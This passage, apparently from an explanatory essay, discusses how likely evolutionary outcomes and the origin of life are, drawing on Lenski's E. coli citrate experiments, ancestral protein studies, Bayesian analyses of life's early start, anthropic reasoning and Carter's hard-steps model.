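| 28 | About 10⁴⁰ |

To judge how likely a trait was to evolve, we need to know whether the intermediate steps were useful, or at least harmless enough to persist. The same question arises for calculations that treat the first living cell as one random draw.

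### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the distant past and letting it run again. He expected a very different living world, and wrote of a million such replays: "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." He thought evolution was full of contingency, meaning that its outcomes often depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently.

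Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould sometimes described the replay experiment as starting from identical conditions and sometimes from slightly different ones. Replaying from identical conditions tests how much chance matters after the start, while changing the conditions tests how much the outcome depends on them.

The philosopher Eric Desjardins has expressed contingency in terms of probability. *Historicity and explanation*, by Ereshefsky and Turner, gives an example in which an outcome requires two events that each have a probability of 0.5, so the outcome's probability is 0.25. If different earlier conditions lower the chance of the first event to 0.2, the outcome's probability falls to 0.1. On this account, a contingent outcome can still be likely. If both events had a probability of 0.95, the outcome would still depend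 on them but would have a probability of about 0.9.

A mutation's effect can depend on which other mutations are present, an interaction called epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, a study of bacteria, explains that without epistasis for fitness, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones and there would be no meaningful contingency. Dawkins's program has no epistasis, because a correct letter is worth the same whatever the other letters are.

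Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thinks that natural selection leaves few good options, so that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes independently. *Anolis* lizards evolved similar sets of body types independently on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico.

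These cases show that some outcomes are repeatable, but not how often evolution repeats itself, because they leave out lineages that faced the same problem and solved it differently or not at all. For example, woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur, does this with its teeth and a long, thin finger. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean had opportunities much like those of the *Anolis* lizards, but evolved a different range of forms.

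Convergence can also depend on shared history. Related animals inherit many of the same genes and ways of developing, which may lead them to evolve the same traits. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes a case that fits both views. Some bryozoans, tiny colonial sea animals, evolved a protective shield and a water-filled sac beneath it. Both structures required jointed spines to evolve first. They appeared 22 and 33 million years after the spines, and each then evolved several times. The spines may have been an accident, but once they existed, the later structures would probably have evolved eventually.

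### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask, where it multiplies a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze a sample every 500 generations, and the frozen cells stay alive.

The flasks contain a little glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. Citrate helps the bacteria obtain iron, and biologists had included far more of it than necessary in this recipe since about 1950. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate as food when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species.

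The populations evolved in parallel in many ways. All twelve evolved faster growth on glucose and larger cells, and at least three genes acquired mutations in every population. Lenski told the Harvard Gazette (*Evolution in real time*, 2014) that the populations were climbing "Mount Glucose in similar, though not identical, ways".

In January 2003 one flask turned cloudy, a sign of unusually dense growth. The researchers suspected contamination, threw the culture away and restarted the population from a sample taken at generation 33,000. Less than three weeks later the new culture turned cloudy too. Genetic tests showed that the cells belonged to Lenski's population and had begun to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. A weak form of the ability had appeared by generation 31,500.

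One explanation was a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time. Another was that earlier mutations had made the ability possible, or easier to evolve, in this population. The ability was unlikely to have come from a simple one-letter change to the ancestor's DNA. The genome has about 4.6 million letters and each population had already gone through billions of mutations, so every such change had probably occurred many times in each population.

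The rarity of the event can't settle the matter, because the whole record is compatible with a constant but very low rate. If the ability were equally likely to arise in any generation of any population, one appearance in 12 × 31,500 generations would suggest a rate of about one in 378,000. The other eleven populations would then have about one chance in four of reaching generation 80,000 without it, and they have done so, according to barricklab's *80,000 Generations*, a post from the laboratory that now runs the experiment.

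### Replays from the freezer

Zachary Blount, then a student in Lenski's laboratory, tested the two explanations by thawing samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. Early and late samples should produce the ability equally often if it needed only one rare mutation, but late samples should produce it more often if it depended on earlier mutations.

Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published the results in 2008. In one experiment, new populations lived under the original conditions, with daily transfers, for up to 3,700 generations. In the other two, the researchers spread large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited several weeks for colonies to grow.

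| Experiment | Replays | Citrate users evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers | 72 | 4 |
| Citrate plates | 340 | 5 |
| Citrate plates, larger test | 2,800 | 8 |

All 17 successes came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The team also tested 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and 9 trillion from 60 strains isolated in the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users. By the rule of three, this puts the ancestor's rate under these conditions below about one in 2.8 trillion cells.

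The replays are good evidence that something changed in the population before it began to use citrate. The date of the change is less certain, because 17 successes spread over so many starting points are too few to show whether it happened at generation 20,000 or a few thousand generations earlier or later. The change also left the outcome far from inevitable, since the great majority of replays from late samples failed too.

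Blount then sequenced the genomes of 29 strains to find out what had happened. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it is normally inactive when oxygen is present. In the successful lineage, a duplicated stretch of DNA placed a copy of *citT* next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. At first this gave the cells only a weak ability to use citrate, and extra copies of the new arrangement strengthened it.

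The *citT* protein expels another useful molecule, such as succinate, for each citrate it brings in. A further mutation turned on the *dctA* gene, whose protein brings the succinate back. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that engineered cells with just the *citT* duplication and the *dctA* mutation can make full use of citrate. Yet the bacteria apparently could not evolve by this two-step route until they had acquired other mutations.

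### Citrate use within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) got the same ability in a tiny fraction of the time. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, they report 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some obtained after as few as 12 generations. In some flasks citrate was the only food. In others they added a little glucose or glycerol but moved the bacteria to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day, so for most of each week the cells had nothing to eat unless they could use citrate.

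They attribute the difference to what happens between transfers. Cells often make extra copies of *citT* by accident, but the copies burden the cells and are easily lost. With daily transfers, these cells benefit from citrate for only a few hours before fresh glucose arrives and faster-growing rivals outcompete them. A week between transfers gives them time to multiply, and having more such cells raises the chance that one will acquire the useful switch. Lenski's strain also has an old defect that keeps *dctA* off, so it needs an extra mutation that the common laboratory strain K-12 does not.

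The results below are for flasks with as much citrate as Lenski's. The weekly experiments lasted nine weeks, with either glucose or glycerol as the extra food.

| Strain | Transfers | Populations that evolved citrate use |
|---|---|---|
| K-12 | Weekly | 15 of 16 |
| *E. coli* B | Weekly | 4 of 12 |
| Lenski's ancestor | Weekly | 6 of 12 |
| Lenski's ancestor | Daily, for about 80,000 generations | 1 of 12 |

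Five of the six successes with Lenski's ancestor were in glycerol, and only one was in the sugar that his populations received. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also did not take that strain as far as the strong form of the ability. But the experiment shows that the ancestor could start using citrate without 20,000 generations of preparation.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, conclude that the trait was not contingent at all. They put the chance of switching on *citT* at about 10⁻⁵ and the chance of the *dctA* mutation at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰. Using the higher figure, they get

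10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁴

They say the long experiment had gone through about 10¹⁴ cells by the time the trait appeared, so they would expect one success. A rough check gives a somewhat lower total of 3 × 10¹³ cells, from twelve flasks that each reached 500 million cells a day for about 5,000 days. That total implies 0.3 expected successes, which is close enough to one for such a loose estimate, though the lower mutation rate would reduce the expected number to 0.03.

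A larger problem is that the calculation gives the chance of both changes occurring in one cell without help from selection, but the successful lineage acquired them separately. Weak citrate users lived in the flask for well over a thousand generations before the strong ones took over. The calculation also treats all cells as equally likely to succeed, so it doesn't explain why late samples did better than early ones in the replays.

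Blount and colleagues reply that the 2016 mutants required prolonged, intense and focused selection. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) give a fuller answer in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, which measured whether weak citrate use was an advantage at different times. It was slightly beneficial in the original ancestor. But early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading rapidly, and a rare citrate user could not compete with the bacteria that carried them. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful.

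Later mutations made citrate use slightly beneficial again. Some of them probably helped cells feed on acetate, a waste product of glucose metabolism. By then, large improvements in growth on glucose had become rare, so a weak citrate user could survive long enough for further mutations to improve it.

This explanation partly supports both groups. Van Hofwegen and colleagues were right that the daily transfers caused much of the delay. But under daily transfers, the trait's chance of evolving also depended on which mutations the population already had, which is what contingency means. Minnich and Hovde say that K-12 would probably have succeeded in all twelve flasks. That difference between strains is also an effect of history, because Lenski's strain inherited its defect from an earlier ancestor. The probability that *E. coli* will evolve to eat citrate depends on the strain and on how long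 the bacteria go between transfers.

### Rebuilding ancient proteins

Biologists can reconstruct some proteins from hundreds of millions of years ago, even without frozen samples from that time. They compare a protein's sequence in many living species, infer the most probable sequence in a common ancestor, and make that protein in the laboratory. The biologist Joseph Thornton and his colleagues have used this method to study receptors, proteins that respond to hormones.

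One of these is the glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to the stress hormone cortisol. *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function* (Carroll, Ortlund and Thornton, 2011) traces it to a gene that duplicated about 450 million years ago. One copy mostly kept its old functions, while the other became less sensitive to all hormones and more selective for glucocorticoids, the group that includes cortisol. Thornton's group had found that the mutations behind this selectivity would have disabled the ancestral protein if they had occurred alone. The protein could tolerate them only because it already had permissive mutations, which had no noticeable effect when they first occurred.

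In 2014 Thornton and the biochemist Michael Harms measured how rare such permissive mutations were. They made a library of thousands of variants of the ancestral protein, added the function-changing mutations, and looked for variants that still worked. They recovered mutations that had occurred in the protein's history but found no alternatives. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 random variants works, the share that would work is probably below one in 1,000.

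Harms and Thornton also found out why so few mutations could have been permissive. Such a mutation had to stabilise particular parts of the protein without upsetting the balance between its active and inactive shapes, and it had to fit both the old structure and the new one. The permissive mutations also gave no benefit of their own, so selection for the later function could not have favoured them in advance. These findings are strong evidence that this particular route depended on luck.

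It is weaker evidence that the function itself was a fluke, because they tested only ways of permitting one set of function-changing mutations. Another set, permitted by different earlier mutations, might have produced the same function. In 2017 Thornton and two colleagues looked for such alternatives in another ancient receptor. They tested 160,000 variants and found hundreds that performed its newer function at least as well as the version that evolved. As with the cards, an exact sequence can be very improbable even though many other sequences would work.

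Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) separated chance from history more directly in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*. They reconstructed several ancestors of the BCL-2 proteins, which help control whether a cell lives or dies, and in repeated runs selected each ancestor for the ability to bind particular partners. Differences between runs from the same ancestor showed the effect of chance, and differences between ancestors showed the effect of history. Over long evolutionary periods, history became more important than chance, and the results became less predictable.

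### How repeatable is evolution?

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. Populations that started out alike usually improved in similar ways, but their genes differed more than their overall performance did. Closely related lineages tended to repeat each other's evolution, and lineages that had been separate for longer did so less.

Selection can erase some of that history. In one experiment, researchers took a strain from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved it to another sugar, maltose. At first, the strains differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose. After 1,000 generations, most of the difference had gone.

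Replays can also show that an apparent fluke was fairly predictable. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually displaced a rival that had been fitter early on, an outcome that would have seemed unlikely from their early growth rates alone. When researchers restarted the contest from early samples, the same lineage tended to win, because its genes made later mutations more beneficial.

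More recent work on *E. coli* has found both repetition and contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving populations often acquired the same mutations, but that many of these helped only in cells that already had certain others. So a population's history can make its next mutations more predictable, even if that history was partly luck. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, found that history can also limit the ability of bacteria to diversify.

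### Replays and mechanisms

A replay measures how often an outcome follows from a particular starting point, even if nobody understands why. Before anyone knew which mutations were responsible, Blount could show that the chance of citrate use had risen. But his replays did not show what would happen under weekly transfers. Van Hofwegen and colleagues expected citrate use to evolve quickly under stronger selection, because citrate users had appeared after 14 days in an experiment published in 1982. They then sequenced their own mutants, which helped them explain why the timing of the transfers mattered.

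Knowing the mechanism can also make an outcome look more likely than it was. Two known mutations are enough for full citrate use, but the replays and later competition experiments showed that cells with only the first mutation would usually have died out under daily transfers. A list of the required mutations would not have shown this obstacle. An estimate based on mechanism has to include whether each intermediate stage would survive, and running the process is often the best way to find out.

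Blount's replays all started from samples of the one population that had evolved to use citrate. We can use them to estimate the chance of citrate use once that population had reached a certain stage, but not the chance that a new population would ever reach that stage. To estimate that, researchers would have to start many more populations from the original ancestor and wait for decades.

For older events, biologists may be able to build the alternatives instead. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a 2026 review, describes how they can now make both the genes and proteins that evolution produced and versions that it could have produced but didn't. This works for a single protein, but Gould's claim about *Homo sapiens* concerns a vast number of steps in changing environments. For most of those steps, nobody knows whether a single change helped immediately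 or several changes were needed before any of them helped.

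## The origin of life: one occurrence, seen by its descendants

Biologists can't rerun the origin of life the way Blount reran evolution by thawing old bacteria. Every known organism descends from the same ancestor, so biologists know of only one origin of life, and they wouldn't exist to study it if it had not happened. Estimates of how likely it was vary enormously. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, contrast scientists who expect life on almost any suitable planet with others who consider it a fluke. Some published probabilities are so low that we should not expect life to arise even once around any star in the observable universe.

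### Life's early start

Earth had liquid water by about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed microfossils are almost 3.5 billion years old, and more doubtful traces of life go back 4.1 billion years. Many scientists have inferred from this early start that life forms easily, because if it took 100 billion years on average, it would be surprising for it to appear in the first few hundred million.

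This inference does not account for an observation selection effect. Balbi and Lingam illustrate it with an urn of red and white balls. If you draw one ball and it is white, you have some reason to think that many of the others are white too. But suppose someone else drew the balls while you slept and woke you only when a white one came up. You would then see a white ball however few there were. Likewise, only planets with life can have observers, so we would find life on our own planet however rare it is elsewhere.

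Selection can also explain why life started early. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, considers the case where intelligence always takes 3.7 billion years to evolve from the first life. By one estimate, the brightening Sun will make Earth unfit for complex life in about 0.9 billion years. Life would therefore have had to start at least 2.8 billion years ago for anyone to study its origin. All observers on planets like ours would find that life had started early, even if it started late or never on most such planets.

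So the useful evidence is how much earlier life started than it had to.

### Two time windows

In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) turned this comparison into a formula. They assumed that once a planet becomes habitable, life arises at a constant average rate of λ per billion years, just as Sevilla and Erdil assumed for earthquakes. The chance that it arises within t billion years is then 1 − e^(−λt).

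Let a be the time from when Earth became habitable to the earliest evidence of life, and b the longest that life could have taken to start and still leave time for us to evolve. We already know that life started within b, because we are here. The likelihood of its starting within a is therefore

P(early start | λ) = (1 − e^(−λa)) ÷ (1 − e^(−λb))

If λ is very large, the numerator and denominator are both close to 1, and so is the likelihood. If λ is very small, the numerator is close to λa and the denominator to λb, so λ cancels and the likelihood is a/b. When life is rare, its start is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. The Bayes factor for a very high rate over a very low one is therefore b/a.

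Spiegel and Turner took Earth to be 4.5 billion years old and habitable after its first 0.5 billion. Two of their cases, in billions of years, are:

| | Optimistic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Earth at the first evidence of life | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Least time needed to evolve intelligence | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Short window, a | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Long window, b | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Bayes factor, b/a | 15 | 1.1 |

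Someone who started with even odds between the two rates would end up 94 per cent sure of the high rate in the optimistic case, but only 53 per cent sure in the conservative one.

Once λ is small, making it smaller hardly changes the likelihood, which seriously limits what we can infer from the factor of 15. A rate of one origin per 100 billion years on each planet fits the early start about as well as a rate so low that life arises once in the observable universe. The early start is evidence against all such rates as a group, but it doesn't help us determine which of them is more likely.

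### Three priors and three answers

To get a probability for λ, we also need a prior. Spiegel and Turner compared three, and in one set of calculations they allowed λ to range from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years. Here is the probability that λ is below 1, meaning that life takes more than a billion years on average, in the optimistic case:

| Prior gives equal weight to | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
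|---|---|---|
| Every rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Every order of magnitude of the rate | 50% | About 10% |
| Every average waiting time | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The first prior makes a slow origin almost impossible and the third makes it almost certain, and the evidence barely changes either conclusion. Life's early start makes much difference only with the middle prior. Spiegel and Turner prefer that prior because it assumes we don't know even the rate's order of magnitude, but the result still depends on the limits of the range. Changing the lower limit from 0.001 to 10⁻²², or roughly one origin in the observable universe, raises the probability of a slow origin given the evidence from about 10 per cent to 38 per cent.

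In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of life arising on an Earth-like planet was above 13 per cent, but they did not make clear that this result depended on their prior. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traced much of their confidence to a uniform prior on the chance of life arising in a fixed interval. Such a prior treats a chance between 0 and 2 per cent and one between 49 and 51 per cent as equally plausible, so it almost rules out a chance of one in a million before any evidence is considered.

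### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) instead treated the evolution of intelligence as a second random event with its own unknown rate, and looked for the lowest odds in favour of a rapid origin of life across all values of that rate.

The lowest odds come from assuming that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Let T be the whole habitable period and t the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. If life is slow to start too, then on the rare planets where both events happen in time, all possible pairs of dates are equally likely. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2, and the pairs that match Earth's record fill a square of area t². The probability of a match is therefore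 2t²/T². If life starts almost at once, only the second date varies, and the probability of a match is t/T. Dividing the second probability by the first gives

odds for a rapid origin = T ÷ 2t

With T at 5.3 billion years, the odds rise as the evidence for life moves back:

| Earliest accepted evidence | Age in billions of years | t | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
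| Carbon in ancient zircon crystals | 4.1 | 0.3 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.2 | 13 to 1 |

The abstract of Kipping's 2025 paper gives these odds as 3:1, 9:1 and 13:1. The last row relies on a 2024 study of LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of everything now alive. The study estimated LUCA's age from the differences between genes that duplicated before LUCA lived, using fossils to calibrate the rate of change. Kipping calls the result "strong evidence" because it passes the conventional threshold of 10:1. But the uncertainty in LUCA's age alone gives a range of about 10:1 to 18:1, and Kipping acknowledges that the date may not survive scrutiny.

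These odds are a Bayes factor, so they must be combined with a prior. A prior probability of 1 in 1,000 for a rapid origin would rise to a little over 1 per cent. The odds also apply only to planets like the early Earth, which Kipping stresses might be extremely rare. Even among planets that look similar, Earth may be unusually favourable to life. Spiegel and Turner point out that if the rate at which life arises varies between planets, observers are more likely to find themselves on one where it is high.

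A rapid origin of life also does not mean that intelligence is common. Kipping's 2020 analysis slightly favoured rare intelligence, at odds of 3 to 2, because we evolved late in Earth's habitable period.

### Is our existence itself evidence?

The calculations so far have used the date life began as evidence and taken its existence for granted. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that we can learn almost nothing about how easily life forms from its existence alone. Whether life forms easily or not, we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where it had formed. The likelihood of that observation is 1 under either hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is 1.

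Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, replies that this misuses old evidence. After a coin has landed heads three times, we still ask how likely that was before the tosses, rather than giving it a probability of 1 whether or not the coin was fair. Whitmire thinks we should treat life on Earth the same way. He also compares the origin of life to a person's conception. If the chance of conception is 85 per cent a year without contraception and 1 per cent with it, then, starting from even odds, your existence makes it about 99 per cent likely that your parents were not using any.

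Whitmire then argues that life's average waiting time is probably either much shorter or much longer than a planet's habitable period, because the waiting time depends on chemistry and the habitable period mainly on the star. To check this kind of reasoning, he notes that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of one year. Life's chance of arising on Earth was close to 1 if the wait is much shorter and, by his estimate, below one in ten if it is much longer. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the fact that life arose here raises the probability of the short wait to above 91 per cent.

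The coin example leaves out the selection effect, because someone who tosses a coin can see it land tails, but nobody can find that their own planet never had life. Whitmire's calculation would be right if someone had picked Earth in advance and then checked it for life. The conception example also leaves out the selection effect when it concerns people in general, because everyone able to ask about conception would have been conceived even if it were extremely rare.

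Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, work through the problem with an imaginary observer, Alice, and discuss two rules from the philosophical literature. Under the self-indication assumption, Alice's existence favours theories that imply more observers, since these give her more chances to exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if someone had picked her at random from all the observers who exist.

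Their method multiplies the chance that Alice exists by the chance that she is the one picked. If there are M observers, the first chance is proportional to M and the second is 1/M, so M cancels as long as there is at least one observer. All that remains is the chance that anybody exists. If each of N planets has a probability p of producing observers, this is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table below applies this to a universe with a million habitable planets:

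| Chance of observers on each planet | Chance on one planet picked in advance | Chance on at least one planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

Whitmire's argument uses the middle column as the likelihood, in which case our existence favours the first row over the second by 500 to 1. If we use the last column instead, our existence doesn't favour either of those rows over the other, though it is strong evidence against the fourth. Brewer and colleagues therefore mostly agree with Carter, but add that our existence counts against any theory under which observers would probably not exist anywhere.

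The last column seems the better choice. The self-indication assumption leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem, in which people become nearly certain that the universe is full of observers without looking at it. In an example from Brewer and colleagues, Alice has spent her whole life in a prison cell. She starts with a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, and concludes from her own existence that life almost certainly arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable planets. Some people accept this conclusion, which gives them a reason to side with Whitmire.

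The self-sampling assumption raises the reference class problem again, because Alice has to decide who counts as an observer. Brewer and colleagues argue that this choice rarely affects the answer if the class is wide enough for the question. If Alice is Welsh and wants to estimate what share of British people are Welsh, she can treat herself as a random British person or a random human, but not as a random Welsh person.

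Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, accept Whitmire's argument, but use the chance of at least one civilisation in the observable universe as their likelihood. If the expected number of civilisations is n, this chance is 1 − e^(−n), which is below 5 per cent when n is less than 0.051. They reject theories that put n below that limit. Their conclusion is close to that of Brewer and colleagues, although the two papers start from opposite sides of the dispute.

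Baak and Snoek also report a 97.6 per cent probability that n is above 1. That figure depends heavily on a prior from earlier work, which gave n a 74 per cent chance of being above 1 before they applied their limit. If n were 1, the chance that at least one other civilisation exists, given that we do, would be only 42 per cent.

Knowing of more habitable planets can even weaken the case that life is likely on each one. Giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of the chance of life on a habitable planet, Balbi and Lingam find a 95 per cent lower limit of 1.5 per cent for that chance if the Milky Way has ten such planets. If it has ten million, the limit falls to one in ten million, because with more planets, life can arise somewhere even if its chance on each is lower. These limits count only planets in our own galaxy, but we could have evolved in any galaxy that produced observers.

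### Carter's hard steps

Carter drew the stronger conclusion that intelligent life is rare, based on when humans appeared. Earth is about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for a total of about 10 billion. It is odd that these times are so similar, because the evolution of intelligence has little to do with how the Sun burns hydrogen. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, then on nearly all planets it doesn't evolve before the star's steady life ends, and where it does evolve, it tends to appear fairly late, as it did on Earth.

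The delay would come from what Carter called hard steps, evolutionary changes that we needed but that were unlikely to happen in the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he compares them to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and a planet stays habitable for a time T. The chance of finishing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the few planets that finish before T, the average time of step r is

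T × r ÷ (n + 1)

If five steps all occur within 6 billion years, they occur on average at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion years, which leaves 1 billion years before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when he thought Earth had about 5 billion years left. Later climate models reduced that estimate to about 1 billion, so he raised the number of steps to five, or six if life began on Mars.

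The formula doesn't depend on how hard the steps are. If each of five steps takes 100 billion years on average, about one planet in 150 million completes them all in 6 billion years. If each takes 1,000 billion, about one in 15 trillion does. But on the planets that succeed, the steps happen at almost the same times on average in both cases. The dates can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how rare intelligent life is.

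Kipping's minimum odds also fall as the number of hard steps rises. The formula T/2t treats everything between the first life and intelligence as a single random event. If four hard steps followed the origin of life, the origin, as the first of five, would have to come early to leave time for the rest. The same kind of calculation then gives odds of roughly T/5t, which with the new date for LUCA is about 5 to 1 instead of 13 to 1.

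### Why an event might appear only once

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, much as Carter's model predicts. But the fit is weak evidence because the model allows the dates to vary by about as much as the average gap.

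An event may seem unique because other cases left no trace. One estimate is that life could have started at least ten times on Earth with only our own line surviving. Complex cells could easily have acquired photosynthesis at other times without leaving a trace, too. The ancestors of plants acquired it by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and now have over 500,000 descendant species on land alone. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago, but biologists know of only three such species. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

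Once life exists, it can also prevent a second origin. Existing organisms might eat or outcompete any new form of life before it became established. Photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, which would have destroyed the conditions in which life began. A single origin is therefore compatible with a process that would otherwise have happened again.

Mills and colleagues also suggest that we arrived late because the atmosphere had too little oxygen. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years. Complex cells and animals need much less, but there was probably too little even for them during the first half of Earth's history. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason for a long delay, but the lack of oxygen is one.

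Part of the question is then how likely oxygen was to rise. Mills and colleagues think its rise may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis existed, but accept that if it was unlikely, it would be a geological hard step. Carter had already suggested in 2007 that oxygen rose because of one of his biological steps. Mills and colleagues have shown that his model isn't needed to explain the dates, provided that oxygen was likely to build up when it did, but they don't claim to have disproved it. The rise of oxygen also can't explain when life began, because life already existed by then.

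### Random assembly

Some scientists have tried to calculate the probability of life from its parts instead of from dates. In the best-known attempt, from 1981, the astronomers Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe put the chance of getting a working enzyme from a random chain of amino acids at one in 10²⁰ and assumed that life needs about 2,000 enzymes. The chance of getting them all at once is then one in (10²⁰)^2,000, or one in 10^40,000. Hoyle compared it to a tornado in a junkyard assembling a Boeing 747.

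The arithmetic is correct, but it describes a process that nobody thinks produced life. In that process, a full set of modern enzymes appears at once, with no simpler stage before it. Cumulative selection could instead have built the enzymes up one at a time, as in Dawkins's program.

Selection can't fully explain the origin of life, however, because it requires something that already copies itself and passes variations on to its copies. Chemistry had to produce the first such thing without much help from selection, and the probability of that depends heavily on its size. RNA is a chain of units of four kinds. A particular chain of 40 units has about one chance in 10²⁴ of forming at random, and a particular chain of 100 has about one in 10⁶⁰. But if one in a trillion chains of 100 units could copy itself, a trillion random chains of that length would contain one on average. To choose among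 these figures, we would need to know how short a self-copying molecule can be and how many sequences would work.

### Endres's information estimate

Endres (2025), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, asks how fast chemistry would have had to accumulate information to build a first cell. He estimates that a simple cell contains about a billion bits and that 500 million years were available, so the average rate would have to be

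1,000,000,000 bits ÷ 500,000,000 years = 2 bits per year

Endres compares this with the information available in the surrounding chemicals. He assumes that a small pool of organic molecules holds about 10 million bits and that a typical molecule lasts a day, which gives about 100 bits per second. Chemistry would need to keep only a tiny fraction of that information.

Endres gets most of the billion bits from the size of a computer program that simulates a very simple bacterium, about 140 megabytes. The genes of such a bacterium contain only about a million bits. He says a billion bits is almost certainly an overestimate. The size of a program also depends on how people wrote it, and the first cell was presumably much simpler than any bacterium alive today. With a million bits, the necessary rate would be one bit every 500 years.

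Steady progress is an even bigger assumption, since molecules break down as well as form. Endres therefore also models the process as a random walk that keeps reversing direction. If the walk moves at 2 bits per year and keeps its direction for about a year at a time, it needs around 10¹⁷ years, ten million times the age of the universe. To finish in time at that speed, it would have to keep the same direction for 250 million years.

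This looks like a strong argument against an unguided origin only because it combines frequent reversals with the lowest speed that could have worked without them. In this model, a walk that moves ten times as fast needs a hundredth of the time. With reversals about once a year, a walk at 0.001 bits per second would finish in 500 million years, and that speed is only one part in 100,000 of the supply that Endres estimates.

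Endres calls his inputs crude and presents the calculation as a way to organise the question. The calculation gives how fast the chemistry would have to proceed, but not the probability that it would proceed that fast. He also mentions the idea that another civilisation sent life here, which would leave the origin of that civilisation's life unexplained.

Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, has a more basic objection to estimates of this kind. There may be 10⁶⁰ possible molecules with up to 30 atoms of just four common elements, while a major database of the small molecules that organisms use lists only about 1,000. Nobody can assign a probability to every molecule in a set that large, or say which of them could have supported some other form of life. Calculations that start from modern cells estimate the probability of this particular result, which is much like calculating the probability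 of one exact order of a pack of cards.

### What a second origin would show

A single independent origin elsewhere would do much more than another early fossil on Earth. Spiegel and Turner imagine that researchers find traces of life that arose separately on Mars within half a billion years of the planet becoming habitable. Assuming the same rate λ on both planets, the likelihood from Earth is multiplied by

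1 − e^(−0.5λ)

No selection effect cancels this factor, because we could have existed whether or not Mars had life. When λ is small, the factor is close to λ/2, so each tenfold drop in λ makes the evidence ten times less likely. In the optimistic case, with equal weight on every order of magnitude down to 10⁻²², the probability that λ is below 1 falls from 38 per cent to about 1 per cent.

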